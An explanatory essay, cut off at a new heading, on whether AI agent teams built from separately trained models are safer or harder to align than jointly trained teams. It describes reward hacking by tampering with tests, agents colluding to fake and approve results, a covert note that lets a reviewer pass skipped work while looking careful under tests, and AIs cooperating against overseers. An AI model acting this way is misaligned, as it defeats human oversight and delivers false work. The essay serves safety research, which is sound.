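# AI agent teams that were never trained as teams: safer, or harder to align?

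## Teams of AI agents and the two claims about them

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act. The model proposes a step, such as opening a file, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. This repeats until the task ends. A team of agents, which researchers usually call a multi-agent system, is two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for the Australian government and found, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, that few organisations connected agents on purpose in mid-2026. The main exception was coding products, in which one agent starts several others to work on parts of a job in parallel.

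Developers usually build a team of AI agents from models that were trained to work alone. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model that writes an answer therefore never adapts to the model that checks it. One reassuring conclusion is that nothing rewarded the team for misbehaving as a team. A worrying one is that the main tools for aligning AI, meaning getting it to behave as the people responsible for it intend, work on one model at a time. Judging either conclusion requires some understanding of what training does to a model.

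### Weights, gradient descent and reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, hold what it has learned. A prompt is input to the model. It can change what the model does in one conversation, sometimes drastically, without changing the weights.

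Gradient descent is the procedure that sets the weights. Training software runs the model on an example and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the output was. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss (the list of these slopes is the gradient) and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

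where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The software repeats this a very large number of times. It moves only the weights that the developers choose to update, so a "frozen" model can take part in training without changing at all, and it pushes only toward whatever the loss measures.

Reinforcement learning is for tasks where there is no correct text to copy, only a score for the result. The model attempts a task several times, a scorer assigns each attempt a reward, and gradient descent makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, use a common version in which the training signal for an attempt is its reward minus the average over all $K$ attempts at the same question:

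$$A_j = R_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} R_l$$

If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, and one attempt in four passes, that attempt gets a signal of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The formula doesn't account for how the attempt passed, so a program that tampers with the test gets the same +0.75 as one that solves the problem, and training strengthens both. This is selection pressure, in which a process makes a behaviour more common because it scored well.

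### How developers build a team

Reid and colleagues divide the software around the model into a harness, which runs the loop of planning, acting and observing, and a scaffold, which gives the model access to tools and memory. Many engineers use "harness" for both, and in that wider sense the harness supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and permissions.

A coding team might have a planner, a writer and a reviewer. If a shop wants its customers to be able to download their order history, the harness sends the planner this request, a role prompt ("you plan software changes") and some relevant files. In *AgentForge* (2026), a framework of this type, the planner returns an ordered list of steps, each with a description, the agent that should do it and, where needed, the file to change. The harness passes a step to the writer, which produces code, and the reviewer accepts the code or sends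 it back with comments. All three agents can be the same model with the same weights, distinguished by their prompts, their tools and the text they have seen.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides work among other agents, called subagents, and assembles their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes this arrangement in Claude Code, the company's coding product, where each subagent works in a separate context window (the text a model can take in at once) and returns a condensed report. Details tend to get lost in these hand-offs. A known weakness of the loop between writer and reviewer is that a reviewer told only to check whether the work is good, without criteria, will approve nearly anything.

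Agents that read and write the same files can influence each other without exchanging messages, and a file that remains after the task ends serves as shared memory. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents identical prompts, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find security holes in 15 open-source projects. The agents built tools for themselves and specialised in different kinds of flaw, although the researchers had not assigned these specialisms.

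### Four ways to arrive at a team

Team-level optimisation is any process that changes a team's weights, prompts or structure according to how well the whole team performs. Teams range from those that have had almost no such optimisation to those produced by it.

| The coding team | What changes in response to a team's score | Which team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models, joined by prompts | Only what an engineer rewrites by hand | This team's |
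| Models with teamwork training, then joined | A member's weights | Some earlier team's |
| Prompts or structure found by automatic search | Prompts, roles, connections | This team's |
| Jointly trained team | The members' weights | This team's |

In the simplest case, an engineer picks three existing models, possibly from three companies, writes a role prompt for each and starts work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) studies a nearly minimal team, in which one model writes code and another reviews it without running it. Each member has had plenty of member-level training, which updates a model on its own behaviour, but none of that training depended on what this team produced. An engineer who sees bugs getting past the reviewer and rewrites its prompt has still taken one step of team-level optimisation by hand, based on a handful of observations. Bai and Shi (2026) note in *MAS-PromptBench*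 that most influential frameworks for agent teams still rely on hand-written prompts.

Suppose the writer's developer had also given it teamwork training, which rewards a model for working with agents other than the ones it will later join. Feng and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, this way by grouping it with three larger frozen models and rewarding it for the group's final answer. Across 24 combinations of task and collaboration method, their training produced the best partner in 21, and it raised the group's score by 4.0 to 5.4 points on average. The gains carried over to tasks and collaboration methods absent from training, and to a group made up of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. So even if the planner, the writer and the reviewer have never worked together, they can bring habits that were rewarded with earlier partners. Better cooperation carries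 over this way, and a habit of deferring to whatever a teammate proposes presumably would too.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many commercial teams fit this description. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, finds that the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code describes how their agents run in parallel but not whether they were trained to coordinate. Anderson, in the August 2026 essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that the public record shows only one kind of multi-agent training at the leading labs, which is training models to serve as subagents, and expects more multi-agent training in future.

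Automatic search leaves the weights alone. Bai and Shi write each agent as a pair $(\theta_i, \pi_i)$, its weights and its prompt, hold every $\theta_i$ fixed, and look for the set of prompts $\pi$ with the best average score:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mu(M(x;\pi),\, e)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a task, $M(x;\pi)$ is what the team produces with those prompts, $e$ is a reference such as a set of unit tests, and $\mu$ is a score between 0 and 1. Their optimiser rewrites one agent's prompt at a time, using the team's result and that agent's own record of the run. The best case gained 24 points and the worst lost 16. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that search more widely, optimising tools, memory policies, the choice of model, which agents exist and who passes information to whom. If the score for the coding team is tickets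 closed per day, a search could easily settle on a reviewer prompt that approves code with little checking. The search would then have put the team under selection pressure without changing any model's weights.

In a jointly trained team, the planner, writer and reviewer attempt tickets together, and the reward for the finished change updates the weights of all three. Zeng and colleagues trained small teams like this, including a pair in which one role answers and the other checks. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and separate trainable weights for each role, the pair's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 28.7% to 57.6%. The checker had learned to send back answers that were cut off for length, and the answering role had learned to complete them on the next turn. A single model trained alone did not learn this strategy. The strategy is harmless, but it shows how joint training fits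 each member's weights to the other members' habits. Joint training could also fit a writer that fakes test results to a reviewer that overlooks them, if that raised the reward. Every role also received the same reward, so wrong answers in successful runs were rewarded too. Working out which agent and which step deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

Real systems can fall between these forms. Zhang calls the Agent Swarm in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the clearest public case of trained orchestration. It can use up to 100 subagents. But according to Zeng and colleagues, Moonshot updated only the orchestrator during that training and kept the subagents frozen, partly to avoid the credit problem.

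A composed team is a group of agents that someone assembles from existing models using prompts, tools and message channels, without training the group as a whole. The first two forms in the table clearly qualify. The third qualifies as far as weights are concerned, but it complicates arguments that rely on the absence of selection.

### The two claims

The safety claim:

> Composed teams are safer, because no training process ever rewarded the team for colluding or for pursuing goals of its own.

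The harder-to-align claim:

> Composed teams are harder to align because safety methods that work through a model's weights never act on the team. Developers are left with prompt-writing and ad hoc tests.

Collusion here means coordination among agents that benefits them or their scores but goes against the rules or purpose set by the people responsible. For example, the reviewer and the writer collude if the reviewer approves a test result despite having evidence that the writer faked it, and both get credit for the closed ticket. An emergent goal, or a goal of the team's own, is an outcome that the team persistently steers toward even though nobody gave that goal to any member.

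The claims look like a contradiction, and people can easily argue them as one. They answer different questions. The safety claim is about how likely bad collective behaviour is to arise. The harder-to-align claim is about how well people can find it and correct it once it has arisen. A rough way to put them on one scale is to ask for the probability that a team does damage and goes on being able to do it:

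$$P(\text{lasting harm}) = P(\text{arises}) \times P(\text{unnoticed} \mid \text{arises}) \times P(\text{uncorrected} \mid \text{arises, unnoticed})$$

"Unnoticed" means that nobody catches the behaviour before it does damage. "Uncorrected" means that the fault stays in the team afterwards, either because nobody ever traces it or because the repairs fail. The vertical bars mean "given that", so the second factor covers only cases in which the behaviour has arisen. (The product leaves out faults that people catch in time and cannot repair. Those matter as well, but there the people can at least switch the team off.)

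The safety claim is that the first factor is low for a composed team, and it implies nothing about the other two. A supporter could also argue that agents with no shared training are easier to monitor, but that would need separate evidence.

The harder-to-align claim holds that the second and third factors are high. White-box inspection, which reads a model's internal activations or weights to learn what it is doing, looks at one member at a time, so it can miss a fault that lies in how two members combine. Even when people find such a fault, a gradient-based safeguard, which changes a model's weights by training, has no team-wide run to train on unless someone sets one up, and doing that starts to turn the team into a jointly trained one. Otherwise, people have to rewrite prompts and test again, and prompts can have little effect. When Anthropic's researchers had swarms of agents build a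 computer game, assigning roles by prompt or naming one agent chief executive made little difference to the result. That experiment was about the quality of the work, though, and a prompt that forbids a specific act may have more effect.

The separation is not perfectly clean, because developers also use safety training to make bad behaviour rarer in the first place. A team that never had safety training might therefore be more prone to failures that come from accident and poor fit, even while it is less prone to those that come from selection. The first factor includes both kinds of failure, but the safety claim covers only those that come from selection. How much that claim matters depends on what share of bad collective behaviour needs selection to get started.

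Both claims can hold at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a jointly trained team develops a given bad behaviour with probability 0.10, the behaviour goes unnoticed with probability 0.3, and it then goes uncorrected with probability 0.2. The probability of all three is 0.006. If the corresponding numbers for a composed team are 0.02, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is also 0.006, so neither team is safer overall. If the composed team's first number is 0.05 instead, its result rises to 0.015, two and a half times that of the jointly trained team, and both claims are still true.

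Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish, for people who run such systems, between prevention controls, which keep failures from happening, and recovery controls, which detect failures under way and limit their consequences. Not training the agents as a team would be a prevention control, if it works. The claim that such teams are harder to align is mostly a concern about recovery.

### Safer than what?

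Whether these teams are "safer" or "harder to align" can be judged against either a jointly trained team or a single model doing the same work.

The claim that teams never trained together are safer is strongest when they are compared with jointly trained teams, because joint training could have rewarded collusion. The claim that they are harder to align is weaker in this comparison. Gradient-based safeguards can in principle act on a jointly trained team as a whole, but the same training also creates selection pressure that could favor collusion.

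The positions of the two claims reverse when the composed team is compared with a single model. The reason behind the safety claim gives the team no advantage here, because no training process rewarded the single model for colluding with teammates either, and it has none to collude with. The harder-to-align claim is at its strongest, because the developer's safety training acted on the same model that does the whole job. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also take the single agent as the baseline, because every team inherits the ways a single agent can fail and adds others that come from interaction. They warn that a team can be unsafe even if each of its agents is safe. They also mention an opposite effect, in which several agents that vote on an answer can cancel out one another's errors.

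Only the second comparison has been measured directly. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of the same model. One of their set-ups is very close to the running example, with a project manager that splits up the work and coders that write code and approve each other's changes. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. On the ten consulting tasks, the gap in ethics was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing the job, which earned them a perfect ethics score, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. In one software run, a coder that had built a fairly balanced news recommender approved without comment a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

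It is unclear how far this generalises. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks, on a scale of 0 to 1, but stayed at 0.14 on the news recommender. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both scored low. So better training of the individual model only sometimes carries over to the team. The results also give no evidence on whether composed teams are safer than jointly trained ones, because the study included no jointly trained team.

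Zeng and colleagues compared the accuracy of four setups: an untrained team, a jointly trained team, a single trained model, and a composed team with that trained model in every role. The composed team matched or beat the jointly trained one in two of the three designs they tried. If joint training often improves performance only slightly, a developer can avoid it for safety's sake without losing much performance. A test of the safety claim would need to compare the same four setups on collusion.

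## The argument that an untrained team is safer

Without such a test, the safety claim rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Agents collude, or steer toward a goal of the team's own, only if some process has favoured that behaviour.
2. Training a team on its joint results is a process of that kind.
3. No process of that kind has acted on a composed team.
4. The members of a composed team do not bring such a disposition with them from their own training.

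If premises 1, 3 and 4 hold, a composed team has no tendency to collude or to pursue goals of its own. Premise 2 gives a reason to expect a jointly trained team to behave worse.

The numbered form of the argument is a reconstruction from five works published between 2019 and 2023. Most of them focus on a different question, such as whether people could safely take advice from superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than any human).

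Even if nobody trained a team together, premise 3 may not hold, because a search over prompts also puts the team under selection pressure without training any of the agents.

It is also easy to confuse three properties that make composed teams look reassuring. First, nobody has optimised the team end to end, meaning as a whole and on its final result, which supports premise 3. Second, the members may be diverse. If their training and objectives differ, they will find it hard to coordinate in secret, which supports premise 1. Third, the members communicate in readable language, so a member with a plan of its own might have to write it down where people can see it. This gives some support to premise 4. A team can have any of these properties without the others. Three copies of one model joined by prompts make a composed team with no diversity, while a jointly trained team can contain three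 different models that write to each other in plain English.

### Whether collusion happens by itself

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could take the form of many services with bounded tasks, without needing a single agent that has goals about the world. In one chapter, he addresses the familiar objection that powerful AI systems assigned to check each other's answers would collude to deceive people. He accepts that each system may have an incentive to join in a deception, and examines when the deception would succeed.

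Drexler argues that collusion is easier when there are few actors, when it can succeed without all of them taking part, when they have similar histories or objectives, when they interact repeatedly and can see what the others did, and when they all know that these conditions hold. Collusion is fragile under the opposite conditions, and he thinks designers would want most of those anyway because they also improve the answers. A designer can ask several different systems for proposals, have several different critics review them, give each system only the information its task requires, and use fixed copies that keep no memory between problems. Any one critic could then expose a deception. Drexler's 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds free communication to the conditions that help collusion and recommends limiting which systems can exchange information.

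This is the best support for premise 1, since collusion this fragile is unlikely to arise unless something encourages it. But the support depends on the design of the ensemble and hardly at all on the absence of joint training. The coding team has nearly the opposite design. It has three agents, and two of them are enough to get a faked test result approved. All three may run on the same weights. They work together on many tickets, and shared files let them see what happened on earlier ones. By Drexler's conditions, then, collusion should be fairly easy in a typical composed team.

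AI systems have turned out less diverse than the 2019 report might lead one to expect. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett (2023) criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models, which are large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett's impression from the report was that people would train a new model from scratch for each task. A commenter in *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* says that the running copies of ChatGPT are all identical. The commenter also notes that the copies do not persist independently, though, and having no memory of earlier dealings is one thing that makes collusion hard.

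Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI alignment, rejects Drexler's conclusion for highly capable systems. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) summarises the worry that AIs with different goals may cooperate so well that they function as a single AI. They might maintain checks and balances among themselves but still act toward humans like an unchecked government.

Yudkowsky made this point to Drexler in an online exchange, using the example of twenty entities much smarter than their overseers. All twenty do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, but the overseers have arranged things so that betrayal looks like the sensible choice. Yudkowsky thought it hubris to expect that to work, because the entities can look for an option the overseers missed. They don't need to share goals. Each can model how the others are likely to reason and cooperate with those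 that seem likely enough to cooperate in return. Humans can't join the arrangement because they can't model the AIs well enough to make the same conditional offer.

How opposed do the goals have to be before this stops working? Another participant worked through a simple case. Suppose two systems can collude against their overseers and then toss a coin for the spoils, or they can fight each other, in which case neither gets anything. If their goals are exact opposites, a win is worth +1 to a system and its rival's win is worth −1, so colluding is worth

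$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

which is no better than fighting. If each system is merely indifferent to the other's goal, colluding is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and fighting is still worth 0. Indifference between the systems is therefore not enough to keep them apart. Yudkowsky allowed that exactly opposite goals might give one system a reason to defect, but thought that setting goals so precisely was far beyond anything current training methods can do. The sums do change if exposing a partner pays. One commenter observed that people would stop using any system they caught in a deception, so if even one of the twenty tells the truth, the others lose everything.

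Drexler replied that none of this addressed the actual proposal, and that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. Drexler thought the word "entities" already assumes too much, since a system can perform a bounded task at a superhuman level without being a mind that wants things. The two disagreed less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky could believe that relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate, but asked what good they would do once stronger ones arrived six months later. Drexler answered that they could design defences in advance. Yudkowsky also preferred one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem to a set of AIs that watch each other, because watching each other requires them to think about deception.

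Some readers took a middle position. One found Drexler convincing for large, carefully designed ensembles, but thought two unconstrained players would almost certainly collude as they approached superintelligence. Others have tried to simplify Yudkowsky's case. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying*, a later essay, treats the arguments from decision theory and from AIs reading each other's code as plausible but unnecessary.

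Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on how the systems were trained. If systems can work out for themselves that collusion benefits them, training need not have favoured it, and premise 1 is false for systems that capable. The safety argument could therefore weaken as models improve, even if nobody trains them as a team. Neither side estimated how capable systems would have to be to work this out.

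Premise 1 also covers emergent goals, which Drexler explains differently. He argues that a system of many services can show "tropisms", tendencies of the whole system that come from local incentives. Software that provides a valuable service tends to avoid being scrapped, and services that compete well acquire resources. Drexler compares this to an economy or an ecosystem and warns against treating it as a will. That seems right, but a persistent drift can do damage without a will. The drift comes from selection, since customers keep the services that suit them and drop the rest. It is therefore consistent with premise 1, but it challenges premise 3, because this kind of selection can act on a composed team after its release.

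### What training on results does to the parts

The clearest account of why joint training might be dangerous is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. It places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, people break the task into steps they understand and supervise those steps. In an outcome-based system, developers optimise the whole system end to end and supervise only the final result.

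MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level, has three networks: one turns the board into an internal state, one works out how a move changes that state, and one evaluates the state and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three together to win games, so the internal state only has to be useful to the other networks and need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a position. Training a coding team jointly on outcomes could have a similar effect. Its reviewer might start out writing comments that describe faults in the code and end up writing whatever text makes the writer's next attempt pass.

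The other danger is gaming. Developers can't express everything they want as a score, so they train on a stand-in, and Ought expects a capable enough system to raise the score by corrupting the measurement if that is easier than doing the work. In a team, one agent often helps measure another's work. Joint training can therefore reward a writer and a reviewer for covering for each other, which is premise 2.

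But a composed team is not automatically process-based. Ought's safety case depends on someone understanding and supervising each step. The coding team's division of labour is understandable, but if nobody reads the messages between its agents, nobody is supervising the steps. Its members may also each have had plenty of outcome-based training. Ought puts Drexler's services in the same position, between process-based and outcome-based systems, with clear roles on the large scale and outcome-based training inside each service.

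In 2023, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, applied similar reasoning to language-model agents whose parts solve tasks that people can understand and pass results along in forms that people can read. He argued that, for a given level of capability, it is safer to rely more on such agents and less on larger models. The individual models can be weaker, and he tied the risk of deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well in training while it has other aims) to the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end. Each step also depends on a model's guess about what a human would approve of. AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, needed only a goal in words, so it had no measurable target to game. Christiano expected that such agents could become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking appeared.

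That comparison is between an assembled system and a bigger model, so it does not show that a composed team is safer than a jointly trained one. It does give a reason to worry about end-to-end training in either case. The point about human approval at every step holds only while the members mostly imitate people. A member that was later trained with reinforcement learning on task results may choose steps for other reasons.

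### Whether developers would leave the team alone

Commenters on both pieces doubted that systems would stay hand-assembled. One told Christiano that splitting up tasks barely helped the models of the time, that AutoGPT did not really work, and that more end-to-end training in complicated environments was the fastest way to get capable agents, though the result would be hard to audit. Christiano expected end-to-end optimisation to improve performance only marginally, and offered to bet on the trend. Models were already doing much better when they wrote out their reasoning and used tools, and Christiano gave a 50% chance that dividing work among model calls with separate contexts would help about as much.

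Ought had already conceded much of the objection. It wrote in its essay that developers can almost always do better on any single measure by training end to end, and that end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Ought hoped that a process-based system might protect itself by having one component reject proposed changes that blurred the roles of the others. A commenter asked why maintainers would install such a component when they would be under strong pressure to improve the final result. The reply was that maintainers have their own reasons to fear the bad behaviour that training on results alone can produce in situations the training did not cover.

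The same commenter made a better argument for Ought's side than Ought did. To control a robot arm, a company could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general movement network. The connected version may well be cheaper, because many customers share the cost of training the general parts. This explains well why composed teams of language models are common, but the reason is purely economic and would disappear if joint training became cheap enough.

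By 2026 both predictions had partly come true. Most teams were still assembled by hand, and jointly trained teams did not always beat composed ones in the comparison by Zeng and colleagues. But some developers had begun to train orchestrators and subagents. This limits how many real teams the safety argument covers, and for how long, but does not count against the argument itself.

The argument does not apply to every form of joint training. In a reply to another commenter, Christiano described reinforcement learning in which the reward for an action depends on an overseer's judgement of the action, not on what happens when the system carries it out. Christiano thought this was about as safe as training a model to imitate people. A developer could train a whole team this way. Premise 2 would not apply, because it is about training on results, but the team might still learn to fool the overseer.

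Leaving the weights alone is not enough to satisfy premise 3 either. In *On the future of language models*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) warns that a search over the harness, which the essay calls scaffolding, can select for agency just as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can. Testing different scaffolds on a wide variety of tasks seems acceptable to Cotton-Barratt, but heavy automated selection on one fixed task seems dangerous, because the winning scaffold may pursue that task in ways its messages do not reveal. The searches over prompts and team structure described earlier are mostly of this second kind when a company runs them on its own product.

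### What the members bring with them

A team's members could have picked up a disposition to collude from any of the three sources of agency that Cotton-Barratt distinguishes in systems made from language models. The model may imitate people or characters in its training text, fine-tuning for performance on a task may have selected for agency, or the scaffolding may supply it openly by stating a goal and prompting the model for plans. Cotton-Barratt finds scaffolding promising because people can read the system's plans and rewrite its goals, but finds fine-tuning frightening because nobody can be sure what goals it has produced. Cotton-Barratt gives imitation little attention, calling it "mostly a sideshow".

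A commenter on *On the future of language models* objected to that label because people are not fully aligned with each other's interests, power corrupts them, and a model that imitates people well could inherit these failings. The objection matters more for teams than for single agents, because the written record is full of colleagues who cover for each other, and a model can learn from it what collusion looks like without ever being rewarded for colluding. The commenter added that human failings are at least familiar, and that societies have partial remedies for them, such as salaries and law enforcement.

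Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the fullest defence of premise 4 in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent, in their sense, is a language model plus files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. They argue that this design avoids some well-known failures of training. In one such failure, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. The user of a language agent can just write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos".

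They also attach numbers to the claim. An earlier estimate by Carlsmith gave the probability that advanced AI escapes human control with catastrophic results, assuming that people build it, as a product of four factors:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third factors by ten and halve the second, which gives about 0.0005. With milder reductions they get 0.019. They chose the reductions for illustration, so the results reflect how strongly they hold the view and are not evidence for it.

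They consider that the model inside the agent might have its own goals. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and doesn't know how its answers would steer the agent. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so to pursue a long plan, it would have to store the plan in the agent's memory, where it would not be secret.

The claim that agents don't know they are in a team no longer holds, because a role prompt tells a model that it is the reviewer in a team of agents, and some developers train models for such roles. The argument about memory is stronger, but it applies only to collusion that needs a plan. Two copies of a model that both tend to overlook other agents' shortcuts will let faults through without exchanging a suspicious message. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest letting an agent act only if, say, ten instances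 of the model recommend the same plan. This catches random errors but does little against a disposition that all ten share, so being able to read the agents' messages is no substitute for diversity among the agents.

They are also not worried by evidence that models sometimes write out reasoning that hides what really influenced their answer. The experiment put hints in its prompts, such as a user's remark about which answer seemed right, and they argue that language agents would not get biased prompts. But members of a team write each other's prompts. A note from the writer that the tests look fine is the same kind of hint, and it comes from the agent whose work the reviewer is supposed to check.

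### What would refute each premise

The premises do not all have to be exactly true for a composed team to be safer. Let $q$ be the probability that some process, either in the team or in its members' own training, has favoured collusion. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the team colludes if so, and $p_0$ the probability if not. Then

$$P(\text{collusion}) = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

Under premise 1, $p_0$ is zero. Premise 2 implies that $q$ is high for a jointly trained team, and premises 3 and 4 imply that it is zero for a composed one. With invented values of $p_1 = 0.2$ and $p_0 = 0.01$, a jointly trained team with $q = 0.8$ has a 0.162 probability of colluding, and a composed team with $q = 0.1$ has a 0.029 probability. If the members' own training often favours collusion, so that the composed team's $q$ is 0.6, its probability rises to 0.124 and it loses most of its advantage. If $q$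 keeps its original values but collusion is fairly likely even when training doesn't favour it, with $p_0 = 0.1$, the probabilities are 0.18 for the jointly trained team and 0.11 for the composed one.

An experimenter could test Premise 2 by giving one team tasks on which collusion would raise its score, and measuring how often the agents collude before and after joint training. If the rate did not rise across a range of tasks and team designs, the premise would be doubtful. A single negative result would be weak evidence, because the agents may never have happened to collude during training, so there was no collusion to reinforce.

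Whether Premise 3 holds for a particular team can be checked against that team's records. Part of the premise is true by definition, since a composed team has had no training as a group. The rest depends on whether anyone searched over the team's prompts or structure, and on what users or the agents themselves have changed since. A log showing that someone tried different prompts and scored them by tickets closed would refute the premise for that team, but outsiders usually can't see such logs.

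Premise 1 needs careful wording before anyone can test it. If any cause at all counts as "a process that favoured it", the premise can't be false. It becomes testable when the process has to be something specific that a developer could have left out, such as joint training, a prompt search or selection by customers. The natural experiment is then to put together models that have never met, remove all of those processes, and see whether they collude when they get the chance. Researchers have run experiments on untrained teams, and a positive result would count against the safety argument. It would not settle whether premise 1 or premise 4 was at fault, because the agents might have worked out on the spot that collusion paid, or might have brought the habit with them. (Whether a team can go wrong when no member has a bad disposition of any kind is a further dispute.)

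An experimenter could test premise 4 on its own by taking versions of the same model from before and after reinforcement learning and teamwork training, and placing each in a team of agents it had not trained with. If collusion rose from one version to the next while the teammates stayed the same, the model's own training would be the source. If every version colluded about equally often, the likely cause would be something they all share, such as their original training text or the incentives in the task. Changing only the incentives would help separate these two causes.

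## What training agents together selects for

Part of premise 2, that training a team on its joint results favours collusion, is a claim about mathematics. When a team has one shared reward, the training software uses the same score to update every agent's weights. For agent $i$, the gradient of the team's expected reward is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R(\tau) - b)\sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\Big]$$

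Researchers call this a policy gradient. Here $\tau$ is one complete run of the team, $R(\tau)$ is the score for that run, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average in the earlier formula. At step $t$ the agent has seen $h_{i,t}$ and takes action $a_{i,t}$, and $\pi_{\theta_i}$ is the probability its weights gave that action. The software moves the weights along this gradient because the aim is now to raise a reward, not lower a loss.

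Training weights every action in a run by the same number, $R(\tau) - b$, so a good score strengthens the pointless detours along with the good code. This is the credit assignment problem again. Over many runs, these effects on the detours cancel out, because detours turn up about as often in bad runs as in good ones. Training therefore strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high score.

Training can strengthen messages too, because a message is an action like any other. A private understanding between two agents is a signal from one and a response from the other, and training strengthens both habits if the runs that contain them score well.

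### A writer, a reviewer and a flawed grader

This example uses only the writer and the reviewer from the coding team, with invented scores. The writer either does the work or skips it and fakes a test report. The reviewer either checks the code or approves it unread. The grader gives most of its marks for a closed ticket, deducts a little for time, and scores a fake test report the same as a real one.

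| Writer | Reviewer | Grader's score | What the shop gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work | Checks | 0.80 | Tested code |
| Does the work | Approves unread | 0.82 | Code that may have bugs |
| Skips the work | Checks | 0.10 | A rejected ticket |
| Skips the work | Approves unread | 0.87 | A closed ticket and no working feature |

Let $p$ be the probability that the writer skips the work and $q$ the probability that the reviewer approves unread. The average score $J$ changes with each of them as follows:

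$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = (1-q)(0.10-0.80) + q(0.87-0.82) = -0.70 + 0.75q$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = (1-p)(0.82-0.80) + p(0.87-0.10) = 0.02 + 0.75p$$

Training makes a behaviour more common when its slope is positive. Suppose each agent starts out cutting corners on one ticket in ten, so the slopes are −0.625 for the writer and +0.095 for the reviewer. At first, training makes the writer more honest, because the reviewer usually catches it cutting corners, and makes the reviewer check less, because checking takes time. A developer who looked at the writer at this stage would see it improving. But as the reviewer checks less, the writer has less reason to do the work, and once the reviewer approves more than about 93% of tickets unread, the writer's slope turns positive too. The pair then drifts toward the last row of the table.

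The writer may not learn to skip work, even after the reviewer has stopped checking. Training can reinforce only what the agents try, and by then the writer may skip work so rarely that few runs include the high reward that skipping now earns.

The outcome also depends on the score in the second row, which looks unimportant. If bugs in unread code lower it to 0.75 and the other scores stay the same, a writer starting from the same place soon skips fewer than 6% of tickets. The reviewer's slope then turns negative, and the pair settles into doing the work and checking it. Cheating together would still earn the highest score, but neither agent can get there through small changes of its own that each raise its score. So a grader that overrates collusion is not enough for premise 2, because training also has to find a way to reach collusion.

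A private understanding can be such a route. Suppose the writer leaves a particular note on the few tickets where it skips the work. On those tickets approval scores 0.87 and checking scores 0.10, so training pushes the reviewer to approve when it sees the note and to keep checking everything else. Once the reviewer approves more than about 91% of the tickets with the note, skipping the work and leaving the note scores higher than doing the work. This happens only if the reviewer learns the cue before training has stopped the writer from skipping work altogether. If someone then tested the reviewer with faulty code that lacked the note, it would look careful.

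A composed pair gets no such push from the grader, because nothing feeds the scores back into the weights. If each agent cuts corners on one ticket in ten, independently of the other, they skip and approve together on 1% of tickets, and that rate is still 1% after a thousand tickets. Rewritten prompts or an agent's own reasoning about the grader could still move the pair to the last row.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices up

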